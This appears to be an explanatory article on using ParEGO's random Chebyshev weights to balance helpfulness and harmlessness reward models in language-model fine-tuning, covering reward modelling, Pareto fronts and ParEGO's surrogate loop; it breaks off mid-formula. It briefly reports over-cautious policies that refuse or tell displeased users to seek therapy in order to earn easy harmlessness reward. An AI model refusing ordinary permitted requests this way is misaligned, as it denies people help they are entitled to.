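# ParEGO's random Chebyshev weights as a way to balance helpfulness and harmlessness rewards in fine-tuning

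## Two reward models and one policy

A developer who turns a trained language model into an assistant wants it to give useful answers without helping anyone cause harm. Multi-objective fine-tuning tries to train for both goals when they conflict. It usually involves two reward models and one policy. Each reward model is a learned network that scores responses on one quality. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The two scores must be weighted against each other. ParEGO, a 2006 algorithm for problems with several objectives that are slow or expensive to evaluate, draws such weights at random instead of fixing them, which makes it a candidate for balancing the two rewards.

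The underlying technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. By 2026 RLHF is one part of a longer pipeline that also includes supervised examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but it remains the main tool for preferences that nobody can write down as a rule.

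### From comparisons to a reward

The raw material is comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

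When two responses have equal scores, annotators pick each one half the time. They pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 88% when it is 2.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. They then adjust the whole network to minimise

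$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. The loss is large whenever the rejected response scores higher. Only differences enter it. Add 5 to the score of every response to a prompt and the loss stays exactly the same, so a reward model has no natural zero.

The sigmoid is a modelling choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that it corresponds to Gumbel noise in the comparisons, and that other kinds of noise lead to other losses. A reward also does not have to be a number. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, describes the growing use of reward models that write a critique. Scalar scores are still the most common format, though, and a rule for merging two rewards needs them.

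Reinforcement learning then raises the score. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without any brake this can carry the policy far from the text on which the reward model is reliable. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

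The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the policy matches the starting model and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses the starting model would rarely give. The strength $\beta$ determines how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

If the policy could be any distribution over responses, this objective would have an exact solution, with $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If two responses are equally likely under the starting model and their rewards differ by 1, the better one is about 2.7 times as likely as the other under the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$, and about 148 times as likely at $\beta = 0.2$. Published values of $\beta$ vary a lot. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless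 Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and thought the penalty might be unnecessary at that size, while Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used 0.2 in *Which Preferences to Train On?*.

### Why helpfulness and harmlessness get separate models

The split between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from how Bai and colleagues collected their data. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance with text tasks and picked the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful response. *Constitutional AI* (2022) also kept the two kinds of data separate.

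Bai and colleagues trained reward models on only helpfulness comparisons or only harmlessness comparisons, and each did much worse than chance on the other kind. A model with no knowledge of harmlessness would score about 50% on harmlessness comparisons, so a score well below that means the helpfulness model had learned something close to the opposite ranking.

Lee and colleagues trained a policy that takes the desired balance between helpfulness and harmlessness as part of its input, and asked it "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, geese, turkeys and larger game, and called hunting exciting. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question." Training on the helpfulness reward model favours the full answer, while training on the harmlessness reward model favours the refusal. At equal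 weights, the policy gave the list and added advice about licences and local law, which is arguably the best of the three responses.

Lee and colleagues also measured the conflict over many prompts. They took responses from a model not yet optimised for either quality and found that the two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order 26% of the time, compared with 50% expected for two unrelated scores. On a summarisation task, with one reward for a good summary and one for faithfulness to the source, the rankings agreed about 44% of the time, and there was much less of a trade-off. The dialogue reward models were small by current standards (both built on GPT-2), so some of the disagreement may come from crude scoring rather than from the two qualities themselves.

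The harmlessness reward is also easier to raise than the helpfulness reward. Bai and colleagues point out that "I can't answer that" is probably enough to earn a very good harmlessness score on a hostile prompt, while a good helpfulness score requires competence. Early in their project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy.

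None of this proves that two reward models are necessary. Bai and colleagues trained single models on a mixture of both datasets, and the large ones learned to reward help in ordinary cases and polite refusal in harmful ones. Multiplying the weight on the harmlessness loss by ten reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter model.

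The better arguments for separate reward models are practical. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) found that crowdworkers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5%) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). A single reward model trained on a mixture also fixes a trade-off before policy training starts, whereas with two models the developer can still change it.

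Two reward models can be used without adding their scores. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 response pairs and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. During reinforcement learning, each general query belonged to one of the two datasets, and only that dataset's model scored the response. The mix of prompts still weights the two rewards. If a fraction $p$ of the prompts are helpfulness prompts, the average reward is $p$ times the average helpfulness score plus $1-p$ times the average safety score. Bai and colleagues changed the same weighting when they made their policies less over-cautious by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

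### Dominance and the Pareto front

To compare policies on two qualities, write $J_1$ for a policy's average helpfulness reward and $J_2$ for its average harmlessness reward, over prompts and sampled responses. Here are five policies with invented scores, where higher is better on both:

| Policy | Helpfulness $J_1$ | Harmlessness $J_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 9 |
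| E | 1 | 9 |

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates C, and D dominates E. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no available policy dominates it, which leaves A, B and D. Their scores form the *Pareto front*, where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

D dominates E, but no policy in the table beats E on both scores, because none exceeds E's 9 on harmlessness. Such a policy is *weakly Pareto optimal*. A developer has no reason to want E, because D is equally harmless and more helpful.

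Most of the work in fine-tuning may be in reaching the Pareto front. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that several rewards can rise together while a system is far from its front, and that unavoidable trade-offs appear close to it. Both scores improve from C to B, but not from B to A.

*Hypervolume* summarizes a set of policies in one number. It is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from a fixed corner to each policy's scores, where the corner, here (0, 0), must be worse than every policy. For the five policies it is 41. Removing C or E does not change it, because dominated policies add no area. Removing B lowers it to 36, and the loss would be larger without C, which is then no longer dominated. A larger hypervolume can come from better policies or from a better spread of them. The number also depends on the corner and on the units of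 each reward, so hypervolumes from different experiments are comparable only if both match.

### The weighted sum, and not knowing the weights

A training run needs one number to maximise. The usual way to get it is linear scalarisation, the weighted sum of the rewards. The developer picks a *weight vector* $w = (w_1, w_2)$ of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

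where $r_1$ is the helpfulness reward and $r_2$ the harmlessness reward, and the KL term is again an average over prompts. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses a weight vector of this kind to encode a user's trade-off. Some papers, among them *Beyond Compromise* (2026), attach a KL penalty to each objective separately. Under a weighted sum this makes no difference, because the weights add up to one and the penalties add up to a single $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$.

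The weighted sum is a strong baseline. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) tested a more elaborate method on helpfulness and harmlessness, holding the KL divergence at the same target for all weights. The new method did better when the system could draw several responses and keep the best. With a single response, it could not beat ordinary training on the weighted sum, which optimises that sum directly.

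The table shows two weaknesses of the weighted sum. With weights (0, 1), D and E both score 9, so the sum does not separate the good policy from the needlessly unhelpful one. This cannot happen when all weights are above zero. The second weakness is that no weighted sum selects B, even though B is Pareto optimal. At equal weights A and D score 5.5 and B scores 5, and at any other weights either A or D scores higher still. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a well-known limit of fixed linear weights where the front bends inward. The scores in the table are invented, and a real front may not bend inward.

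Even without a dent, the right weights are hard to guess. Suppose that on some prompt a full answer beats a refusal by 2 points on helpfulness and loses by 2 points on harmlessness, that the starting model finds the two equally likely, and that $\beta = 0.2$. The formula for the optimal policy then gives a refusal about 98% of the time at a helpfulness weight of 0.3, and the full answer about 98% of the time at 0.7. Nearly all the change in behaviour happens between those values. Where that range lies depends on the size of the score gaps, which the developer does not choose.

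Dai and colleagues trained with seven fixed ratios of harmlessness to helpfulness, from 0.01 to 100. Five of them improved one quality but worsened the other, and only the ratios 1 and 2 gave a moderate balance. Their own method, which maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm, did better than all seven in comparisons judged by GPT-4. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also uses constraints, on the grounds that the two qualities have "no natural scalarization". Constraints are a reasonable choice for a developer who knows what level of safety is acceptable. Otherwise, they replace an unknown weight with an unknown threshold, and each threshold still yields one policy.

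Such a developer would want to see the options first, either as a set of policies spread along the front or as one preference-conditioned policy that takes the weight vector as an input and changes its behaviour accordingly. The brute-force way to produce the set is a separate training run for each weight vector. Lee and colleagues did this for eleven weight vectors with a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 102 GPU hours, while their single conditioned policy took 9. Neither figure is large for a model of that size, but using eleven times the compute would be a much greater burden for a frontier model. Evenly spaced weights also use that compute poorly, since under a weighted sum they can land on very unevenly spaced points of the front.

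ParEGO draws a new random weight vector at every step and combines the objectives with a Chebyshev function, which depends mainly on the worst weighted shortfall from a target rather than on the sum. Can these random weights produce the range of trade-offs when the objectives are learned reward models?

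## How the Chebyshev function picks a trade-off

Chebyshev scalarisation counts only a policy's worst weighted shortfall from a target. The target is the reference point $z = (z_1, z_2)$, usually a pair of scores slightly better than any policy can reach. The shortfall on objective $i$ is $z_i - r_i$, where $r_i$ is the policy's reward on that objective, for now its average over prompts and responses. The best policy is the one that solves

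$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{i}\; w_i\,(z_i - r_i)$$

The name comes from the Chebyshev metric, which defines the distance between two points as their largest difference on any coordinate. Many papers spell it "Tchebycheff". Some flip the function's sign so that larger values are better, as Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2023) do in *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities*.

Three new policies, again with invented rewards, show how this differs from a weighted sum. The reference point is (1, 1), and the last two columns use equal weights. A higher weighted sum is better, as is a lower Chebyshev value.

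| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Shortfalls | Weighted sum | Chebyshev value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

No weighted sum selects C, just as none selects the balanced policy in the earlier table. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness, the sum is $0.2 + 0.7w$ for A, $0.9 - 0.7w$ for B and 0.5 for C. A beats C when $w$ is above 3/7 and B beats C when $w$ is below 4/7, so at least one of them beats C at every weight.

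The Chebyshev function at equal weights does select C, which scores 0.25, while A and B each score 0.4. A misses the harmlessness target by 0.8, and its excellent helpfulness doesn't offset that. C stays the best choice for any $w$ between 5/13 and 8/13 (roughly 0.38 to 0.62). A is best above that range and B below it.

The choice between the two functions is partly a value judgement. Moving from C to A gains 0.4 on helpfulness and loses 0.3 on harmlessness. At equal weights the sum goes up, but the Chebyshev value gets worse. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) calls the Chebyshev function "less compensatory" for this reason. The Chebyshev function may suit a developer who thinks very helpful answers cannot make up for a large drop in safety. Likewise, B's high harmlessness does not make up for its poor helpfulness. A policy that refuses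 nearly everything closely resembles B.

### Right angles and dents

On a plot with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, all outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means moving that line as far up and to the right as possible while it still touches an available policy. At equal weights, the furthest such line passes through A, B and the point (0.55, 0.55), which is just beyond C.

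The Chebyshev function has right-angled contours. To score 0.25 or better at equal weights, a policy must reach at least 0.5 on both objectives. The outcomes that score exactly 0.25 form an L with its corner at (0.5, 0.5) and its arms pointing up and to the right. The corner is at the reference point when the value is zero and moves down and to the left as the value increases. The first policy the L meets is selected. At equal weights, the corner moves along the diagonal and the L meets C first. In general, the corner moves away from the reference point along a line with direction $(1/w_1, 1/w_2)$, as Miettinen (1994) describes in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*.

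The Chebyshev function has contours with corners, so it can pick an outcome in a dent that the weighted sum's straight contours pass over. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that for the weighted sum to be good enough, the available outcomes, together with everything worse than them, must form a convex region. C breaks this condition. If the developer can also choose between A and B at random for each conversation, the average is (0.55, 0.55) and C is no longer worth having. A later section discusses this possibility.

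The Chebyshev function also helps on a straight front. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, consider two actions with rewards (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), and policies that choose between them with any probability. The possible average rewards form a straight line. A weighted sum selects one end of the line at unequal weights, and every point ties at equal weights, so a developer cannot use it to single out (0.6, 0.4). Chebyshev weights of 2/3 and 1/3 select that point when the reference point is just above (0.8, 0.8). Weighted sums have the same problem on the straight front in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026).

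### Which policies the function can reach

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* that, for a front of any shape, a solution is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if it minimises the Chebyshev function for some weight vector.

Miettinen's proof for Pareto-optimal points also gives the weights a developer can use to select a particular policy. Each objective gets a weight proportional to one divided by the policy's shortfall on it, which makes all the policy's weighted shortfalls equal. Any policy with a lower Chebyshev value would need a smaller shortfall on every objective, which is impossible because the first policy is Pareto-optimal. For A, the shortfalls 0.1 and 0.8 give weights of 8/9 and 1/9. At those weights, A has the lowest Chebyshev value, about 0.09, compared with 0.44 for C and 0.71 for B.

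Conversely, an outcome that minimises the function must be Pareto optimal if it is the only minimiser, because a policy that dominated it would have no larger shortfall on either reward and would also minimise the function. If several outcomes share the minimum, some of them may not be Pareto optimal. For example, a policy D with rewards (0.5, 0.4) is as helpful as C but less harmless. At weights (0.6, 0.4), C's weighted shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.2, and D's are 0.3 and 0.24. The function takes the larger shortfall, so both policies score 0.3, and it does not steer training towards C even though D is only weakly Pareto optimal.

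Qiu and colleagues proved the same results for reinforcement-learning policies. They also showed that some subset of the weight vectors yields the Pareto-optimal policies and no others, but a developer does not know that subset in advance.

### What the augmented term adds

ParEGO closes the gap by adding a small multiple of the weighted sum of shortfalls:

$$\max_{i}\; w_i\,(z_i - r_i) \;+\; \rho \sum_{i} w_i\,(z_i - r_i)$$

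*Multiobjective Optimization on a Budget of 250 Evaluations* (Knowles and Hughes, 2005) sets $\rho$ to 0.05. At equal weights, A and B then score $0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.45 = 0.4225$ and C scores $0.25 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.275$, so C still wins easily. The extra term matters for ties. At weights (0.6, 0.4), C now scores 0.325 and D scores 0.327, so C wins.

This works whenever all weights are above zero. If one policy dominates another, its largest weighted shortfall is no bigger and its sum of weighted shortfalls is strictly smaller, so the dominated policy cannot be a minimiser. But some of ParEGO's weight vectors contain a zero. At weights (1, 0), harmlessness drops out of both terms, and C and D tie again. Miettinen describes a version that avoids this problem by adding the *unweighted* sum of shortfalls.

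The drawback of the augmented function is that it misses some good policies. The extra term slopes the arms of the L, which makes the corner too blunt to fit into narrow dents. For example, policy E, with rewards (0.6, 0.21), has 0.3 less helpfulness than A and 0.01 more harmlessness. The plain Chebyshev function selects E when the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.61 and 0.67, but the augmented function with $\rho = 0.05$ does not select it at any weights. For a close relative of the augmented function, *Approximate solutions to the multiple-choice knapsack problem by multiobjectivization and Chebyshev scalarization* (2023) gives a safe upper limit on $\rho$ when there are finitely many options. For E and A, $\rho$ would have to stay below 0.01/0.29, or about 0.034.

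Few developers would want E, so the loss is probably small. But a difference of 0.01 in average harmlessness would matter if it came from a rare and serious failure.

A smaller $\rho$ excludes fewer policies. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* uses 0.001, mainly to break ties. *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023) notes that choosing $\rho$ well is generally difficult. Miettinen also describes a method without $\rho$, which first minimises the largest weighted shortfall and then, among the solutions that tie, minimises the sum of shortfalls. This method reaches every Pareto-optimal point and no others, but it needs a second optimisation.

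### From weights to points

When the available policies form a continuous front, the optimum usually sits at the corner of the L, where the weighted shortfalls are equal. (The function also has a kink there, which makes it awkward for gradient methods and which smoothed versions remove.) Setting $w_1(z_1 - r_1) = w_2(z_2 - r_2)$ gives

$$\frac{z_1 - r_1}{z_2 - r_2} = \frac{w_2}{w_1}$$

Each reward's shortfall from its target is inversely proportional to its weight. If helpfulness has twice the weight of harmlessness, the policy ends up half as far from the helpfulness target as from the harmlessness target. *A Generalized Scalarization Method for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2022) states the same rule geometrically, with the optimum lying where a line in the direction $(1/w_1, \ldots, 1/w_m)$ meets the front.

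The rule can also turn a desired outcome into weights. Steuer and Choo used it this way in an interactive procedure they proposed in 1983, which Miettinen describes in detail. The procedure generates many scattered weight vectors, solves the Chebyshev problem for a selection of them, and shows a person a handful of the results. After the person picks a favourite, the procedure computes the matching weights from the inverse shortfalls and generates the next batch close to them. The person's choice therefore determines where later weights fall, whereas ParEGO draws its weights purely at random.

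With only a few separate policies, an exact balance is rare, and a range of weights selects the same policy. *Analysis of the weighted Tchebycheff weight set decomposition* studies these ranges. If the developer draws $w$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and only A, B and C are available, the function selects C 23% of the time and A and B about 38% each.

On a continuous front, the spacing of the points depends on the front's shape. If the front is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and the reference point is (1, 1), the balanced policy has a helpfulness of exactly $w$, so evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced points. If the front instead bends inward to form a quarter circle around the reference point, an example used in *SURFACE* (Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen, 2026), weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 put the points at angles of 0, 18, 45, 72 and 90 degrees. Random draws then land about twice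 as densely at the ends as in the middle, where helpfulness and harmlessness are similar. This is still far better than a weighted sum, which would select only the two ends.

The map from weights to points is nonlinear and unknown in advance, so *SURFACE* estimates it from the solutions found so far and then moves the weights to spread the points as the user wants. It builds on the two-objective method in *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026), which mainly analyzes the weighted sum.

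*SURFACE* also divides each shortfall by its weight instead of multiplying, so that the shortfalls are proportional to the weights. With two objectives this only swaps the two weights, so a uniform draw stays uniform, but with three or more it changes how the points spread.

### The reference point and the units

Moving the reference point can change which policy the same weights select. At equal weights and a reference point of (1, 1), C wins. Raising the helpfulness target to 1.5 changes A's shortfalls to 0.6 and 0.8, and C's to 1 and 0.5. A then wins because its largest weighted shortfall is 0.4, against 0.5 for C. Under a weighted sum, moving the reference point would add the same constant to every policy's score and leave the ranking unchanged. *Algorithm Configurations of MOEA/D with an Unbounded External Archive* (2020) found that the reference point had a large effect on the Chebyshev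 versions of an evolutionary algorithm that solves many scalarised problems side by side.

A reference point that is too low makes part of the front unreachable. On the straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), lowering the helpfulness target from 1 to 0.8 gives the balanced policy a helpfulness of $0.8w$, so no weight vector with two positive weights selects a policy with helpfulness above 0.8.

The problem gets worse if policies beat the target on both objectives. Compare a policy at (0.6, 0.45) with one at (0.45, 0.6), using a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, where lower Chebyshev values are better. With the reference point at (1, 1), the more helpful policy wins, 0.32 against 0.44. With the reference point at (0.4, 0.4), all the shortfalls are negative, and the more harmless policy wins, −0.04 against −0.01, which reverses the intended effect of the weights. Rewards normally rise during fine-tuning,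 so a policy could cross a target set too low partway through a run. Taking absolute values, as some versions of the formula do, does not help, because the function then penalises the policy for exceeding the target.

Qiu and colleagues avoid these problems by placing the reference point just above the best value that any policy can reach on each objective. In fine-tuning, finding those values requires training a policy on each reward alone, and a reward model's arbitrary offset leaves no natural maximum to use instead. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes fixing the point before the search or adapting it during the search. The drawback of adapting it is that the same weight vector may stand for different trade-offs at different times.

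The scale of each reward also affects the choice. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, with the target at 2, A's shortfalls become 0.2 and 0.8 and C's become 1 and 0.5, so A wins again at equal weights. Doubling a reward's scale has the same effect as doubling its weight. This is also true of the weighted sum.

A change of units also spoils the even spacing on the straight front. If all harmlessness scores and the harmlessness target are divided by four, a weight of $w$ leads to a helpfulness of $4w/(1+3w)$. Evenly spaced weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 then give helpfulness values of 0, 0.57, 0.8, 0.92 and 1. Half of all random draws land in the most helpful fifth of the front, although the policies have not changed.

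The usual remedy is to rescale each objective first. ParEGO rescales every cost to between 0 and 1 using its known or estimated limits. Zero is then the best possible cost, so ParEGO's formula needs no separate reference point. *Divide and Conquer* (2024), a paper on multi-objective reinforcement learning, divides each objective by the distance between its ideal value and its nadir, an estimate of the worst value on the Pareto front. Rescaling removes the effect of arbitrary units, but equal weights then treat half the attainable range of helpfulness as worth half the attainable range of harmlessness, which a developer may not agree with.

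The range also has to be taken over the right policies. Miettinen advises using only Pareto-optimal solutions, not everything available. Suppose an early policy, too badly behaved to deploy, scored (0.2, −5). Including it makes the harmlessness range −5 to 0.9, which shrinks differences in harmlessness between the good policies to about an eighth of their former size relative to helpfulness. At equal weights, A then beats C by a wide margin.

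## ParEGO step by step, and its cost when each trial is a training run

*ParEGO* (Knowles, 2006) extends EGO to several objectives at once. EGO is a 1998 algorithm for minimising a single objective when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money. In each trial, one chooses values for $d$ design variables and measures the resulting objectives. Knowles and Hughes give the example of tuning a mass spectrometer, where each trial was a 20-minute experiment and the chemists ran only 180.

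ParEGO minimises its objectives, so lower numbers are better in what follows. Subtracting a reward from its target gives the shortfall from the previous section, which ParEGO can minimise.

### One pass through the loop

For $d$ variables, ParEGO first runs $11d-1$ trials in a Latin hypercube. This design cuts the range of each variable into $11d-1$ equal slices and places the trials so that no two share a slice of any variable. With two variables, the 21 trials test 21 different values of each, whereas a 5-by-5 grid tests only five values of each in 25 trials.

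The algorithm then rescales each cost to between 0 and 1 and draws a weight vector uniformly at random from an evenly spaced lattice, on which every weight is a multiple of $1/s$. For $k$ objectives, the lattice has $\binom{s+k-1}{k-1}$ vectors. With two objectives and $s = 10$, there are eleven, from (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.9) up to (1, 0).

Next, ParEGO combines each past trial's costs into one score, using the augmented Chebyshev function with $\rho = 0.05$. With weights (0.3, 0.7), a trial with costs of 0.4 and 0.2 has weighted costs of 0.12 and 0.14. Its score is the larger weighted cost plus 0.05 times their sum, or $0.14 + 0.05 \times 0.26 = 0.153$. The table gives the scores of this trial, P, and two others under three of the eleven weight vectors.

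| Trial | Costs | Weights (0.1, 0.9) | Weights (0.3, 0.7) | Weights (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.191 | 0.153 | 0.297 |
| Q | 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.568 | 0.443 | 0.193 |
| R | 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.224 | 0.516 |

ParEGO then fits a Gaussian process to the scores in the current column. A Gaussian process is a surrogate model: it predicts the score of an untried setting cheaply and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. It assumes that similar settings have similar scores. More exactly, the scores at any group of settings follow a joint normal distribution, with a covariance $k$ that usually shrinks as two settings move apart. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, a paper on tuning language models with this technique, give the standard formulas. For a new setting $v$, the predicted score and its variance are

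$$\mu(v) = \mathbf{k}(v)^{\top}(K+\Lambda)^{-1}\mathbf{s}, \qquad \sigma^2(v) = k(v,v) - \mathbf{k}(v)^{\top}(K+\Lambda)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(v)$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ lists the past scores minus their average. $K$ contains the covariances among past trials, $\mathbf{k}(v)$ contains the covariances between $v$ and each past trial, and $\Lambda$ contains the noise in each measurement.

The formulas are easy to follow with a single past trial. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 before any trial, and the past trial scored 1 above average and has a correlation of 0.8 with the new setting. Without noise, the model predicts a score 0.8 above average for the new setting, with a standard deviation of 0.6. With a noise variance of 0.25, the prediction falls to 0.64 above average and the standard deviation rises to 0.70.

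To choose the next trial, ParEGO looks for the setting with the highest *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a setting would beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Mo, Duro and Purshouse (2025), in *Surrogate Strategies for Scalarisation-based Multi-objective Bayesian Optimizers*, write it as

$$\mathrm{EI}(v) = \big(s^{*}-\mu(v)\big)\,\Phi(t) + \sigma(v)\,\phi(t), \qquad t = \frac{s^{*}-\mu(v)}{\sigma(v)}$$

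where $s^{*}$ is the lowest score so far, and $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. At weights (0.3, 0.7) the score to beat is P's 0.153. One candidate has a predicted score of 0.140 and a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives an expected improvement of 0.0135. Another has a worse prediction, 0.170, but a standard deviation of 0.06, and its expected improvement is 0.0164. ParEGO runs the second. It will probably disappoint, but if it succeeds it may succeed by a lot, and either way the model learns more from it.

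An evolutionary search finds the setting with the highest expected improvement. It checks thousands of candidates, which takes little compute because it uses only the surrogate model's predictions. ParEGO then runs a trial with that setting, stores both objective values, and begins the next pass with new weights.

### Why new weights build up a front

Each pass minimises a single number, so with fixed weights the search would close in on a single trade-off. Changing the weights changes which trial is best. R is best at (0.1, 0.9), P at (0.3, 0.7) and Q at (0.7, 0.3), so over several passes the search works outwards from each of them. ParEGO keeps each trial's objective values separate, so it can rescore past trials under new weights without running new ones. At the end, the trials that no other trial dominates form the estimate of the Pareto front.

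In ParEGO, a trial chosen for one weight vector also improves the surrogate model for the others. In a 250-trial search over two variables with eleven weight vectors, 229 trials follow the initial design, or about 21 per vector, which would be a small budget for a separate search.

*CrystalMO-TuRBO* (2026) describes this combination, random Chebyshev weights at every step with one Gaussian process on the merged score, as the distinctive part of ParEGO. An alternative, choosing the trial expected to add the most hypervolume, targets the whole front directly but takes more computation at each step. *Update of PHYSBO* (2026) gives this extra computation as a reason to prefer ParEGO, but the saving matters little when each trial is a training run that takes hours.

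### The original tests and their conditions

Knowles compared ParEGO with NSGA-II, a popular evolutionary algorithm that improves a population of solutions by selection and mutation. He tested both on nine artificial functions with two to eight variables and two or three objectives, and compared results after 100 and about 250 trials. NSGA-II did well compared with random search even on so few trials. ParEGO did significantly better than NSGA-II, particularly in its worst runs, which matter to anyone who can run only one search.

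Knowles and Hughes then compared ParEGO with Bin_MSOPS, which repeatedly places trials in the largest empty regions near good solutions. Each algorithm ran 21 times on each function. ParEGO scored better on hypervolume for seven of the nine functions after 100 trials and for six after 250. It did best on functions where good solutions were rare. On one such function, the front ParEGO typically found in 250 trials dominated every one of 1,000 random trials.

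One of ParEGO's losses was on VLMOP2, a function whose front bends inward, the shape for which the Chebyshev function has the clearest advantage over a weighted sum. ParEGO's hypervolume was about 4% lower after 250 trials because it concentrated on a few good regions and spread poorly along the front. So although the Chebyshev function can select every point on a front, a short search may not find them all.

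Knowles and Hughes also said they had in mind problems where a trial takes minutes or hours, money limits the number of trials, and only one can run at a time. In these problems, repeated trials give very similar results, the number of variables is low to medium, and the objective functions vary without being very rugged.

Fine-tuning runs meet some of these conditions. They are slow and expensive, and a developer may well want to tune only a few settings. But unlike the test functions, they are noisy, because both the training and the sampled responses involve chance. Duro, Purshouse and Salomon (2019) adapted the algorithm to uncertain evaluations in *sParEGO*. A later section covers noise in more detail.

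The one-at-a-time condition is easier to relax, because a company with many GPUs can train several policies in parallel. *LLM-Driven Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Algorithms* (2026) describes a version called qParEGO that proposes a batch of trials and draws new weights for each. A batch of eight runs could explore up to eight different trade-offs, but the results of one run couldn't be used to choose the settings for the others.

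### Guarantees for random weights

The 2006 abstract reports experiments and no proof of convergence. *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* (2020) later proved results for a close relative. It returns to rewards, where higher is better, and measures gains above a bad corner $z$ instead of shortfalls below a target. For a set $Y$ of outcomes on $k$ objectives,

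$$\mathrm{HV}_z(Y) = c_k\;\mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\Big[\max_{y \in Y}\;\min_i\Big(\max\big(0,\tfrac{y_i - z_i}{\lambda_i}\big)\Big)^{k}\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ is a random direction with no negative components and $c_k$ is a constant.

With two rewards, the formula computes an area in polar coordinates. The expression inside the expectation is the squared distance from the corner, in direction $\lambda$, to the edge of the region that the policies dominate. The area is $\pi/4$ times the average of this squared distance. For a single policy one unit above the corner on both rewards, the average is $4/\pi$, which gives the correct area of 1. Policies that do well on average over random directions therefore have a large hypervolume, which is a stronger reason to use random weights than variety alone.

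The guarantee concerns *regret*, the hypervolume still missing compared with the true front. After $T$ trials, the missing hypervolume is at most of order

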